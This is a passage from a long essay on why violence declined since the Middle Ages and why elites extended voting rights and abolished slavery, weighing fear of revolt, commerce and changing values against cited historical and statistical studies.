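Medieval homicide rates can change greatly with a few killings or with the choice of years. Oxford had about 6,000 people in the 1340s, so a single killing added almost 17 to its yearly rate per 100,000 people. Carl Hammer's much-quoted rate of 110 for the town uses four of the six years of coroners' rolls he had. He left out the first and last years, which had the fewest killings, because he thought their records were incomplete. Martin Schüssler set aside the years in which Nuremberg's records mention no killings and arrived at rates of 20 to 65. Including those years in which the clerks recorded other crimes lowers the average to about 7.5.

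Other errors make the past look too peaceful. In early Amsterdam, perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a trial, so counts based on court records miss most killers. Better medicine has reduced deaths from violence, but probably not until the late nineteenth century, after most of the decline in homicide had happened. The decline since about 1600 is therefore much more certain than the size of the decline since the Middle Ages.

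The sociologist Norbert Elias proposed an explanation in the 1930s, before historians had assembled these figures. In *The Civilizing Process*, he argued that kings gradually took control of the use of force and turned knights into courtiers, who got ahead by charm and planning. Meanwhile, trade made people depend on long chains of strangers. Both changes rewarded people who could control their tempers. People restrained themselves at first out of prudence and later out of habit, and the habit spread from the court to everyone else.

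In Elias's account, then, checks came first and changed people's characters. But a courtier who no longer stabs his rivals may still be happy to ruin them, because self-control is not the same as kindness.

Eisner finds some support for Elias. Violence among the elite fell especially sharply, and so did public fights between men over honour. But he doubts that the state's power to punish explains much of the decline. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had few soldiers and a small bureaucracy. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants but stayed violent.

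Eisner thinks trust in the state may have mattered more in reducing violence than the state's power to coerce. In the 1300s, a Zurich butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher for insulting his family. The judges called it an honourable manslaughter, fined him and let him return to respectable life. People can give up that sort of revenge when they believe a court will defend their reputation, even if it has few constables.

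Trust is not always benevolent, however. Eisner quotes the historian Randolph Roth, who found that the sudden fall in homicide in colonial New England coincided with "intense feelings of Protestant and racial solidarity" among the colonists during wars against Native Americans and the French, not with stronger courts or better policing.

### Pinker's five forces

Pinker agrees with much of Elias's account and names five historical forces that reduced violence. The first two, the state and commerce, are mainly checks. Two others are changes in attitude. Pinker uses "cosmopolitanism" to mean the reading, travel and mass media that help people see the world from a stranger's point of view, and "reason" to mean a growing habit of treating violence as a problem to solve and of refusing to put one's own interests above other people's. "Feminization", the growing influence of women and their interests,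 is partly a check and partly a change in attitude. Women who vote can punish a warlike government, and Pinker also thinks a culture that respects women glorifies fighting less.

The growth of commerce fits the homicide figures fairly well, because killings fell first in England and the Low Countries, which were becoming the most commercial parts of Europe. But Florence and Venice had been home to rich merchants for centuries and were still very violent. Trade may reduce violence only where people also trust the courts, or it may have changed people's habits slowly. Laboratory experiments can partly test whether markets make people fairer as well as more careful.

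Cosmopolitanism and reason, at least in the form Pinker emphasises, came too late to have started the decline. By Eisner's averages, homicide fell by nearly three quarters between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries, before the novels and humanitarian pamphlets of the eighteenth. The Reformation and the spread of schooling came early enough, but they taught discipline at least as much as sympathy.

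The timing fits feminization even less well. Homicide was already very low in much of northern Europe before women could vote anywhere in the region, and violence increased across the West between about 1960 and 1990, just as women were gaining much more influence. That increase is also hard to explain by state power, since Western governments had not become weak. Eisner, in *Modernity Strikes Back?*, attributes both the long fall and the later rise to changes in cultural ideals about how people should live.

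### The end of judicial torture

There is a much stronger case that changes of heart reduced cruelty by courts. For centuries, judges in continental Europe could have suspects tortured to obtain confessions. Prussia restricted the practice in 1740 and ended it in the 1750s, Austria abolished it in 1776, and France did so in two steps during the 1780s. Gruesome punishments also disappeared. Britain stopped burning women at the stake in 1790, and revolutionary France replaced breaking on the wheel with the guillotine.

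Criminal suspects had almost no leverage, and some of the rulers who protected them were absolute monarchs. Frederick the Great restricted torture in the first days of his reign, with no crowd forcing him to. In *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), the historian Lynn Hunt connects the turn against torture with novels such as Samuel Richardson's *Pamela*, which invited readers to share the feelings of a servant girl. Voltaire campaigned on behalf of Jean Calas, a Protestant merchant whom the authorities in Toulouse had tortured and broken on the wheel in 1762 for a murder he probably did not commit. In 1764, Cesare Beccaria argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* that torture was unjust and useless, because it led courts to acquit tough criminals and convict weak innocent people.

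The legal historian John Langbein offered a less flattering explanation in *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977). Under the old rules, a court could impose a death sentence only with two eyewitnesses or a confession, so judges tortured suspects to get confessions. By the seventeenth century, before the philosophers attacked torture, judges could send a suspect to the galleys or a workhouse on weaker evidence, so they had less need for torture.

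Langbein's argument explains why rulers could do without torture better than it explains why they wanted to, and it does not cover the cruel punishments. The reforms are good evidence that sympathy can protect people who have no power, but the reformers gave up little to make them. The reforms could also be reversed. Stalin's and Hitler's police tortured prisoners on a huge scale when no independent court or newspaper could stop them.

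### When the police leave or arrive

If fear of punishment keeps people peaceful, violence should increase when the police disappear. Montreal's police went on strike for a day in October 1969. That day, robbers raided several banks, looters emptied many shops, and two people died: a provincial policeman and a burglar shot by a householder. During a police strike in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo in February 2017, the police union counted more than 120 killings in about a week. The state usually had three or four a day.

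Denmark went without its police for longer, starting in September 1944, when the German occupiers arrested them. The legal scholar Johannes Andenaes reported that robberies in Copenhagen rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred. Fraud and embezzlement, where the victim usually knows who is responsible, did not increase in the same way. We would expect this pattern if some people had behaved well only because they feared being caught. Still, most people in all three places did not rob anyone, though habit may have restrained some of them.

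Professional policing, which London introduced in 1829, had smaller effects. In *The Impact of the First Professional Police Forces on Crime* (2021), Anna Bindler and Randi Hjalmarsson used trial records to compare districts with and without the new force. They found a lasting fall in robbery but none in homicide. England's homicide rate had already fallen to about 2 per 100,000 by then, so modern policing cannot explain most of the long decline in homicide.

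Some very violent societies have also become peaceful without being conquered. Among the Waorani of Ecuador, who lost more than half their people to violence, cycles of revenge continued despite repeated truces. According to Works in Progress, peace came when many Waorani adopted the Christianity of Protestant missionaries. Their new faith may have made them more benevolent, but it also gave each family a reason to believe that the others would stop killing, an assurance Hobbes thought only a sovereign could provide.

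### States that kill their own subjects

The power that lets a state suppress violence among its subjects also lets it kill them. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist Rudolph Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, several times his figure for deaths in battle. That is roughly 70 deaths a year per 100,000 people worldwide, about three times the homicide rate of medieval England. He later raised the total to 262 million, after adding deaths under colonial rule and deciding that Mao was responsible for the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962.

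Rummel mostly collected published estimates, good and bad, and chose a figure somewhere in the middle. His total for the Soviet Union, about 62 million, is far above what most historians have found since the Soviet archives opened. Tomislav Dulić checked the figures for Yugoslavia in 2004 and found that Rummel had relied on unsound sources and greatly overstated the killing under Tito. Even if Rummel's first total were three times too high, though, governments would still have murdered more than 50 million people.

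R. J. Rummel concluded from his count of people killed by governments that "power kills; absolute power kills absolutely". Most of the victims lived under dictatorships, and democracies did most of their killing abroad or in colonies, among people who could not vote against them. This is what we would expect if a balance of power restrains governments. But dictatorships often come to power through war or revolution, and those conditions would make mass killing more likely under any kind of government.

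### Trade, nuclear weapons and war

No world state exists to punish governments that attack each other, so any decline in war needs another explanation. Commerce is one candidate. Erik Gartzke's *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) studied disputes between countries from 1950 to 1992 and found that rich countries with open financial markets were less likely to fight each other. Once he accounted for wealth and open markets, democracy no longer seemed to make a difference.

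His explanation is partly that conquest is less profitable than it once was, because rich economies depend on skills and services, which an invader cannot easily carry off. Investors also move their money out of a country that seems to be heading for war. A president who keeps threatening a neighbour while the stock market falls is visibly accepting economic losses, so the neighbour has reason to believe the threat. The two governments can then strike a bargain without fighting to find out who is more determined.

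Gartzke's conclusion about democracy is less secure, because Allan Dafoe (2011) reanalysed the data and found that the peace between democracies held up. Commerce has also failed at times to prevent major wars. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and Russia was selling large quantities of gas to Europe when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

Nuclear deterrence rests purely on mutual vulnerability. If two countries can each destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither can gain from striking first, whether or not it cares about the other's people. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies for more than 40 years but never fought each other directly.

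We cannot rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to test whether they kept the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War would have been enough to prevent a third. Pinker is also sceptical of the nuclear explanation, partly because countries without nuclear weapons have defied countries that have them, as Argentina did when it seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. Nina Tannenwald has argued that a moral taboo helped to stop American leaders from using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, which had none. Those leaders also had to consider how the Soviet Union would react, so fear may have helped to restrain them too.

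### Has war declined at all?

The great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. Pinker treats this "Long Peace" as part of the decline of violence, but his critics reply that very large wars are so rare that a long gap between them proves little. If wars on that scale started at random, once a century on average, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 45 per cent, even with no decline in the underlying risk.

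Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2016) studied two thousand years of war records in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. A few enormous wars account for so many of the deaths that the average death toll of the recorded wars is a poor guide to the risk. They estimated that the true average is at least three times as high, and found no sign that a long quiet period makes the next great war less likely.

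In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset examined 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, the probability that a war kills at least *x* people is roughly proportional to *x*<sup>−0.53</sup>. Wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30 per cent as common, and wars at least a hundred times as deadly are about 9 per cent as common, so we can't safely dismiss a world war as a freak event. Clauset calculated that the postwar peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could confidently call it a change in the underlying pattern.

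In *Only the Dead* (2019), Bear Braumoeller measured how often states use force separately from how deadly the resulting wars become. Relative to the number of pairs of countries that had a realistic opportunity to fight, the use of force did not decline over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a whole, and fell only after the Cold War ended. He found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate.

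These results do not show that the risk of war has stayed the same, because large wars are so rare that even a real decline would take a very long time to detect. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Céline Cunen and colleagues, 2020) examined wars of all sizes, not just the largest, and found that their deadliness probably fell, most likely around 1950. That date is consistent with the nuclear explanation, but also with revulsion at the Second World War or the growth of trade after it.

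Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946. Eight of these were between states, up from two in 2023. One was between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, up from 187,000 in 2024, according to OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026). Rustad's *Conflict trends* (2026) put the 2025 total at more than 255,000.

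Even so, Uppsala's total is only about 3 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, far below the estimates for hunter-gatherers, so a person's average risk of dying in war remains low by historical standards. But that average includes billions of people who live nowhere near a war. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people in 2025. About 76,500 people died in attacks on civilians, more than five times as many as the year before, mainly because of the massacres after a paramilitary force captured El Fasher, in Sudan. The laws of war forbid such massacres, but nobody in the city was strong enough to enforce them.

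## Who gained the vote, and whether fear of revolt won it

If elites widen the vote because they fear revolt, reform should follow unrest, and it often has. But a bad harvest can both start riots and turn voters against a government, so a reform that follows a riot may not be a response to it. Researchers have therefore looked for unrest that spread to some places but not others for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

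### The Swing riots and the election of 1831

England had a wave of unrest like this just as the fight over the Reform Bill began. On 3 August 1830 farm labourers rioted in Sevenoaks, Kent. By November labourers across much of the south and east were burning haystacks and smashing the threshing machines that took away their winter work. They sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing", the name of an imaginary avenger. Most were protesting against hunger and low wages, and few seem to have had any plan for Parliament.

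Most of the riots fell between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on reform. The Commons had just passed the reform bill by a single vote, 302 to 301, and Earl Grey had asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The Whigs and a few Radicals supported the bill, and nearly all the Tories opposed it.

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted the number within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies averaged between nine and ten riots, but 35 had none. They then tested whether reformers did better in 1831 where there had been more riots, after allowing for past voting, patronage, voting rules and the local economy.

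Reformers won about 43 per cent of English seats in 1830 and 57 per cent in 1831. By the simplest estimate, each extra riot nearby raised their share by about half a percentage point. Aidt and Franck calculate that this explains about half of the swing, but their figures, 5.2 points out of 13.7, come to less than two-fifths. They also compared constituencies that had at least two riots nearby with similar ones that had one or none. By this method, the riots added about 14 points to the reformers' share in the first group, which would account for roughly three-quarters of the national swing.

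Their third method uses the way the riots spread. Labourers tended to join in when they saw riots or heard about them from travellers, so the unrest moved outwards from Sevenoaks along the main roads. A town's distance from Sevenoaks therefore helps to predict how many riots it had, but should not otherwise have affected whether its voters turned to the Whigs that winter. Economists call such a measure an instrumental variable, and use it to isolate the part of the rioting that local politics did not cause. By this method, each riot added 2.5 points, about five times the simplest estimate.

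That last figure is hard to take literally. If it were right, the nine or ten riots per constituency would have added about 24 points, and without them the reformers would have lost ground at a time when most political newspapers supported reform. Sevenoaks is also in the far south-east, so anything else that moved the south-east towards the Whigs that winter would look like an effect of the riots. When Aidt and Franck allow for each constituency's latitude and longitude, distance from Sevenoaks no longer predicts the riots well, although a test designed for that problem still detects an effect.

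The simplest estimate is more convincing because it passes several checks. The riots do not predict how the same places voted in 1826, in the summer of 1830 or in 1835. Riots between 50 and 75 kilometres away made no clear difference to the vote in 1831. So it is unlikely that the labourers happened to riot in places that leaned towards the Whigs.

There is little sign that the voters pitied the labourers rather than feared them. Many voters were tenant farmers, and the rioters were burning their haystacks. The Whig government sent in troops, and in *Captain Swing* (1969) the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé count 19 executions and nearly 500 men transported to Australia. Aidt and Franck find that reformers did better in counties where courts had punished the rioters more harshly, but worse in counties where the government had set up special courts to try rioters.

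### The rioters got nothing

The Reform Act gave the vote to men in towns who occupied property worth £10 a year, and to tenants in the countryside who paid at least £50 in rent. Farm labourers met neither requirement, and most of them could not vote until 1884. Two years after the Act, the reformed Parliament cut back the poor relief that many of them depended on.

This does not fit the simple version of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, in which the people who threaten to revolt get the vote. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that the rioters would become useful allies for better-off people who wanted radical change. If reform satisfied the middle class, the labourers would have nobody to lead them.

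Some radicals saw the bill in much the same way. In November 1831 the *Poor Man's Guardian*, a newspaper for working people, published an attack on the bill, which Osborne reprints. The writer imagines a rich man who owes twenty men a sovereign each. He pays the five strongest, cleverest and most influential in full, and asks them in return to "keep off these fifteen clamorous rascals". The five stand for the middle class and the fifteen for the workers.

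The power explanation can account for this, but it becomes less comforting, because a group can frighten the powerful into a concession that then goes to someone else. Fear of revolt won the vote for the people whose desertion would most weaken a revolt, and they did not include the poorest and angriest.

By the time of the Second Reform Act, in 1867, urban workers were well organised. In May of that year the Reform League, which campaigned for votes for working men, held a meeting in Hyde Park that the government had banned but did not dare to stop. About two weeks later Benjamin Disraeli, who was steering the bill through the Commons, accepted an amendment that added several hundred thousand voters. The historian Royden Harrison thought fear played a part, but Maurice Cowling thought Disraeli was mainly trying to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Statistics are less help here than for 1831 because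 reformers organised the protests themselves, so we cannot treat the unrest as independent of politics.

### What Earl Grey wanted to prevent

Even if voters were frightened in 1831, the Whig leaders may not have acted from fear. Grey made his much-quoted remark about preventing revolution in his first speech as prime minister, on 22 November 1830. This was more than three months before Lord John Russell introduced the reform bill. Replying to another peer, Grey said that anyone who would reject a moderate reform must "expect revolution and not reform".

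This supports Osborne's view that Grey meant electoral change and not an armed rising. According to the *Poor Man's Guardian*, Grey also said that he wanted "to put an end to such hopes and projects" as universal suffrage and the secret ballot. But in the November speech, made in the month when the Swing riots were at their height, he also warned against "violent disturbance". He may well have meant both, since people who wanted universal suffrage and could not get it might have taken up arms.

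The Whigs had other motives. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that their main goal was to constrain the executive. In 1830 the government could control 28 English seats through the Treasury's influence, and the Whigs had good reason to dislike this because they had been in opposition for most of the previous 25 years. Aidt and Franck add that the Whig leaders had favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly out of conviction and partly because they expected respectable property owners to support them.

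Aidt and Franck claim fairly little. The bill had to clear five hurdles to become law, and their evidence concerns only one of them, the election of 1831. They think Parliament would have reformed itself eventually without the riots, but not in 1832.

### Revolutions in other countries

Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, studied whether fear of revolt led to voting reforms across Europe between 1820 and 1938. They measured the threat by revolutionary events in other countries, because the same political quarrels might have caused both a country's own riots and its reforms. They assumed that events abroad would alarm a government more if they happened nearby or in a place with a similar language.

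Aidt and Jensen argue that rulers don't know how close their own people are to revolt, so they treat a revolution in a neighbouring country as a warning. In the earlier example, the rich elite's lifetime income is worth 30 if they keep power safely and 24 under democracy. Suppose they normally put the chance of a revolution at 1 per cent a year. In Aidt and Jensen's model, they would extend the vote only if news from abroad raised their estimate of this year's risk above about 13 per cent.

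Aidt and Jensen tested this in two ways. They tracked the share of potential voters who had the vote in each country, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit all of them. They also estimated the chance that a country would reform in a given year. Both methods pointed to the threat of revolution as a major cause of reform. War also seemed to help, but they found little support for the theory that countries become democratic as they grow richer and better educated.

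The weakness of this approach is that a revolution abroad can spread ideas about rights and give hope to reformers at home, as well as frighten a king. William II of the Netherlands is supposed to have said that he turned from a conservative into a liberal overnight in March 1848, a few weeks after the revolution in Paris. A conversion that quick looks like fear, and the constitution he accepted still left most Dutch men without a vote. But the Dutch liberals who wrote it had held their views for years, and the news from Paris gave them a chance to act on them.

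Aidt and Jensen's model also leaves out temporary payments to buy off the poor. Their results therefore suggest that frightened elites made concessions, but do not test whether the commitment problem led them to extend the vote instead of making such payments.

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, is more sceptical that elites chose reform at all. He examined every transition to democracy since 1800 and concluded that theories of deliberate choice, including choice from fear of revolution, can explain at most about a third of them. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their grip on power. Argentina's generals, for instance, fell from power after losing the Falklands War, which they had started. This counts against the theory that the vote is a calculated promise, but it does not support the benevolence explanation either, because rulers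 who lost power by mistake did not give it up out of kindness.

### Russian peasants who rebelled and got fewer seats

A government facing unrest can share power, hand out money or send in troops. A study that finds more reform in troubled times therefore cannot distinguish Acemoglu and Robinson's theory from the simpler view that people who make more trouble win more rights. Their theory predicts that groups that are dangerous nearly all the time will win fewer rights, because the elite can keep buying them off.

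*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) tested that prediction in Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the zemstvo, an elected local council that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. In each of 365 districts, the law fixed how many seats went to rural landowners, urban property owners and peasants. Peasants had about 40 per cent of the seats on average, and a majority in only eight districts.

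Dower and colleagues compared these seats with how often peasants had rebelled between 1851 and 1863. Peasants had a slightly smaller share of seats in districts with more unrest, with a difference of about one percentage point between a fairly quiet district and a fairly troubled one. But the records of unrest are patchy, and errors in them tend to hide a real relationship. So they used the past extent of serfdom as an instrumental variable, since serfs had rebelled more often than other peasants. With this method, the peasants' estimated share was 48.3 per cent in a fairly quiet district and 38.5 per cent in a fairly troubled one.

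Serfdom is an imperfect instrument because the government allocated seats partly by property. Districts with many serfs probably had more land in noble hands, which could have cost the peasants seats even if they had never rebelled. Dower and colleagues adjust for population, soil and distance from Moscow, among other things. They also repeat the analysis using religious divisions, which caused unrest in different places from serfdom, and get broadly similar results.

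So far, this favours Acemoglu and Robinson. But if the government denied power to unruly peasants because it could buy them off, it should have spent more on them, particularly where it created no zemstvo. Dower and colleagues found the reverse in the growth of rural schools between 1860 and 1880. The relationship between unrest and new schools was more negative in districts without a zemstvo than in those with one.

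The government may have been reluctant to give power to people it feared. In Solikamsk, one of the most rebellious districts, it gave the landowners more seats than there were nobles qualified to fill them. In two quiet districts of Kazan province, with similar numbers of nobles, it let peasants dominate the council. Fear of revolt was one reason the tsar freed the serfs in 1861, but three years later the same fear seems to have reduced the representation of the most rebellious among them. Neither they nor the English labourers gained much say in government by rioting.

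### American states that wanted settlers

Most white men in the United States gained the vote without threatening anybody. At independence, most states let a man vote only if he owned property or, in a few places, paid taxes. Almost none of the states that joined later had a strict property test, and by the 1850s the original states had abandoned nearly all of theirs.

The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff (2005) explain this partly by a shortage of people. The new western states had plenty of land and needed settlers to raise its value and share the cost of government. A man who disliked the terms in Ohio could try Indiana. Settlers therefore had leverage, which came from the threat to go elsewhere and involved no violence.

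Rhode Island was the main exception. It kept its property test until the 1840s, by which time it excluded more than half of the state's white men. In 1842 Thomas Dorr led an armed attempt to replace the state government. The attempt failed, but a new constitution soon gave the vote to most men born in the United States, while keeping the property test for immigrants. It also restored the vote to black men, some of whom had helped the government put down the revolt. Both the threat of revolt and loyal service in resisting it seem to have helped men gain the vote.

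Elsewhere, black men often lost the vote as white men gained it. New York's constitution of 1821 dropped the property test for white men but required black men to own property worth $250. Pennsylvania excluded black men altogether in 1838. New Jersey had let women with property vote since 1776, but in 1807 it took the vote from women and black men. The politicians behind the changes in New York and New Jersey acted partly for party advantage, because they thought these voters favoured their opponents. If the new voting laws had come mainly from a belief in human equality, the same politicians would probably not have widened the vote for white men while taking it from others.

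### Votes for women

Women are the largest group ever to have gained the vote, and fear of revolt explains their case least well. Some campaigners in Britain did try to coerce Parliament. In May 1911 the Commons gave a women's suffrage bill a majority of 167. The following March, suffragettes smashed hundreds of shop windows in London, and a few weeks later a similar bill lost by 14 votes. Irish members worried about Home Rule had also changed sides, so the window-smashing was not the only reason for the defeat, but it plainly did not frighten the Commons into agreeing.

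In *Forging the Franchise* (2018), the political scientist Dawn Teele argues that women won the vote when politicians needed new supporters and women's movements were large enough to seem likely to supply them. Politicians who felt secure had little reason to take the risk. This helps explain why several western American states, where elections were more open, gave women the vote long before most of the East.

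The campaigners' strategy also mattered. In 1912 Britain's largest suffrage organisation, which was peaceful, allied with the Labour Party and began to help its candidates against Liberals who opposed votes for women. This gave women a way to take seats from the government even though they could not vote. Parliament gave women the vote in 1918, at the end of a war in which the country had needed both soldiers and women workers. It limited the vote to women over 30, partly so that they would not outnumber male voters.

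France shows how the same calculation could keep women from voting. The Chamber of Deputies voted for women's suffrage by a large majority in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922. The Radicals, who were strong in the Senate, expected women to vote as their priests told them. According to Teele, many French suffragists shared that worry and were slow to build a mass movement that would have included Catholic women. French women did not get the vote until 1944.

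Teele's account is closer to the power explanation than to the benevolence one, but the leverage she describes is unusual because politicians wanted votes that women could cast only after the reform. Her account also leaves some decisions to chance and personal feeling. New Zealand's upper house approved votes for women by 20 to 18 in 1893, after two opponents switched sides because the prime minister's scheming against the reform had angered them. In 1920 the Tennessee legislature settled the question for the whole United States when Harry Burn, a young member, changed his vote after receiving a letter from his mother.

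Affection of that sort may partly explain why men conceded the vote to women more peacefully than the rich conceded it to the poor. Most men lived with women they cared about, and many expected their wives to vote as they did. Acemoglu and Robinson also think the reform cost the rich little. Even so, the economist Grant Miller (2008) found that child mortality fell by 8 to 15 per cent after American states gave women the vote, as politicians responded by spending more on public health.

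### Whether the elites changed their minds

English voters turned to reform most sharply in places where labourers had burned haystacks a few months earlier, during the Swing riots. A change in elite values would not explain that pattern, though it could have produced many of these reforms without any threat or electoral calculation. But reformers already held 43 per cent of English seats before most of the riots began, so fear of the riots cannot explain that earlier support. The riots could produce a majority only because so many people already wanted reform. Some of them wanted it for selfish reasons, and even a sincere belief that manufacturers deserved a voice did not necessarily mean concern for labourers.

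Robinson, who helped develop the theory that fear drove reform, now thinks social scientists have underestimated ideas. His April 2025 lecture, "The Political Impact of Ideas: Evidence from England", dealt with the seventeenth century and the overthrow of James II in 1688, not with the extension of the vote (UChicago News, *James A. Robinson to present 2025 Ryerson Lecture on April 23*, 2025).

According to University of Chicago Magazine's *The measure of an idea*, Robinson, Acemoglu and three colleagues are using a language model to search parliamentary debates and other texts for the arguments of John Locke and Robert Filmer. Locke held that political authority comes from the people, and Filmer that kings receive it from God. The team then checks whether politicians who argued like Locke were more likely to vote against the king, after accounting for factors such as whether they were merchants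 or Catholics. Robinson's preliminary answer is that they were, and that ideas mattered.

It is hard to know which came first, since a member who had already decided to oppose the king would have found Locke's argument convenient. Even if the result holds up, it concerns beliefs about who has the right to rule, and a person can hold those firmly without caring much about the poor. But the result does suggest that Acemoglu and Robinson left something important out of their model by assuming that people act only on their material interests.

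Switzerland provides more direct evidence that people changed their minds, because the men there decided the question in national referendums. In 1959 about two-thirds of them voted against giving women the vote in federal elections, and in 1971 about two-thirds voted in favour. There was no prospect of a revolt, and no individual voter stood to win office by agreeing. Some men may have been embarrassed that their country was so far behind its neighbours, and more women had jobs and incomes of their own by then, but a great many men had evidently come to think that the old rule was wrong. But in 1990 the men of Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small rural canton, again refused to let women vote in cantonal affairs, and the federal supreme court had to overrule them.

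## The abolition of slavery

Swiss men lost very little by giving women the vote in 1971, but Britain lost a great deal by turning against slavery. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic, and in 1805 British colonies used slave labour to produce 55 per cent of the world's sugar. Parliament still banned the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833, and the Royal Navy spent decades hunting other countries' slave ships. In 1869 the historian W. E. H. Lecky, quoted on The Victorian Web, ranked Britain's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations.

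Abolition is the hardest case for the power explanation. Enslaved people in the Caribbean could rebel, and often did, but they could not threaten anyone in Britain. The Africans whom the British navy rescued at sea could offer it nothing in return. So anyone explaining abolition by power has to show that Britain gave up less than it seems to have, or that somebody with leverage wanted slavery to end.

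### Did slavery still pay?

Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the abolitionists won because slavery no longer mattered much to people with money, so Britain gave up little by ending it. In his account, profits from the slave trade helped pay for Britain's first factories, and industrial growth then made the sugar colonies dispensable. Import duties protected West Indian planters from foreign competition, so British consumers paid extra for their sugar. Manufacturers wanted wider markets abroad and had less and less reason to support the planters' monopoly.

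Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had destroyed a thriving business. The West Indies' share of British overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent from 1803 to 1807. The decline came over the next 35 years, when sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while production in rival slave economies more than tripled. The planters of 1833 were in trouble partly because Parliament had cut off their supply of new slaves while their competitors could still import them.

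Most historians now accept Drescher's dates. Heblich, Redding and Voth (2022) have revived a different part of Williams's argument by showing that slaveholding wealth helped British industry to grow, but this does not explain why Britain gave slavery up. Williams was also right that sugar mattered less relative to the rest of the economy as the cotton mills multiplied. That made abolition easier to afford, but it does not show that abolition was profitable.

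### What it cost

Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call the campaign against the slave trade the most expensive moral effort abroad in modern history. They estimate that it cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

| Source of loss | Per cent of national income a year |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55 |
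| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05 |

The rows add up to 1.95 per cent, a little more than Kaufmann and Pape's total of 1.78 per cent. Either figure is roughly eight times the share of income that rich countries gave in untied foreign aid between 1975 and 1996.

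The navy, the diplomats and the courts account for only about a fortieth of the cost. More than half is business that British merchants lost with slave traders and slave colonies. That part is uncertain, because merchants could move their ships and money into other trades. Some of the compensation also stayed in Britain, where many slave owners lived. But Britain gained little to offset the losses. The navy's new bases in West Africa were thousands of miles from the main sea routes, and the trade in African goods that some campaigners had promised did not develop.

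Kaufmann and Pape also estimate that about 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly of disease. Sullivan, in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade*, puts the deaths among seamen at around 2,000, but Kaufmann and Pape also count soldiers and officials.

Many people supported abolition knowing that it would cost them money. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose sales to Africa. Duties on foreign sugar cost consumers at least £5 million a year between 1835 and 1846, and abolitionists defended the duties because cheaper foreign sugar was grown by slaves. Over those eleven years, consumers paid nearly three times as much as Parliament had paid the slave owners. The public then lost patience, and Parliament equalised the duties in 1846. Production boomed in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slavers were taking more than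 78,000 people a year from West Africa, almost as many as ever.

### From disapproval to action

Plenty of people in eighteenth-century Britain thought the slave trade was wicked and did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, Christopher Leslie Brown argues that historians have paid too little attention to this gap between belief and action. He compares it with eating meat. He thinks we know perfectly well that it is cruel, but the cruelty is out of sight and eating meat is "just what we do".

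Brown thinks the American Revolution helped close the gap. Everyone in the empire except the slaves had benefited from keeping quiet about slavery. When Britain and its colonies fell out, American patriots blamed British slave merchants and the British blamed American planters, so both sides had now said publicly that someone was guilty. In 1787, campaigners in London, most of them Quakers, founded a society against the slave trade.

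The Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet is the only opponent of slavery Brown can think of who had no other purpose that mattered to him as much. Thomas Clarkson, whom Brown considers the movement's most important figure in England, was in his twenties and also wanted to make his name. Brown does not think such motives made the campaigners insincere, and there is no reason why they should, since a surgeon can want to be famous and still care whether her patients live. But he also says the campaigners never really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, which suggests that their concern had limits.

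### Fear of God and the balance of parties

Kaufmann and Pape are more sceptical about the campaigners' concern for humanity. The core of the movement was Protestant Dissenters, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers, who worshipped outside the Church of England. The law barred them from the universities and many public offices. They saw the planters, the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy as one corrupt establishment, and they were especially angry that planters persecuted missionaries who preached to slaves. Slavery was one of several national sins they wanted to root out.

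They also expected God to punish Britain if it did nothing. In 1807 the abolitionist James Stephen asked why a country with such just institutions faced war and possible revolution, and told his readers to look to Africa and the West Indies for the sources of God's wrath. This fear works much like a check on power, but it restrains only believers and doesn't require the victims to have any power.

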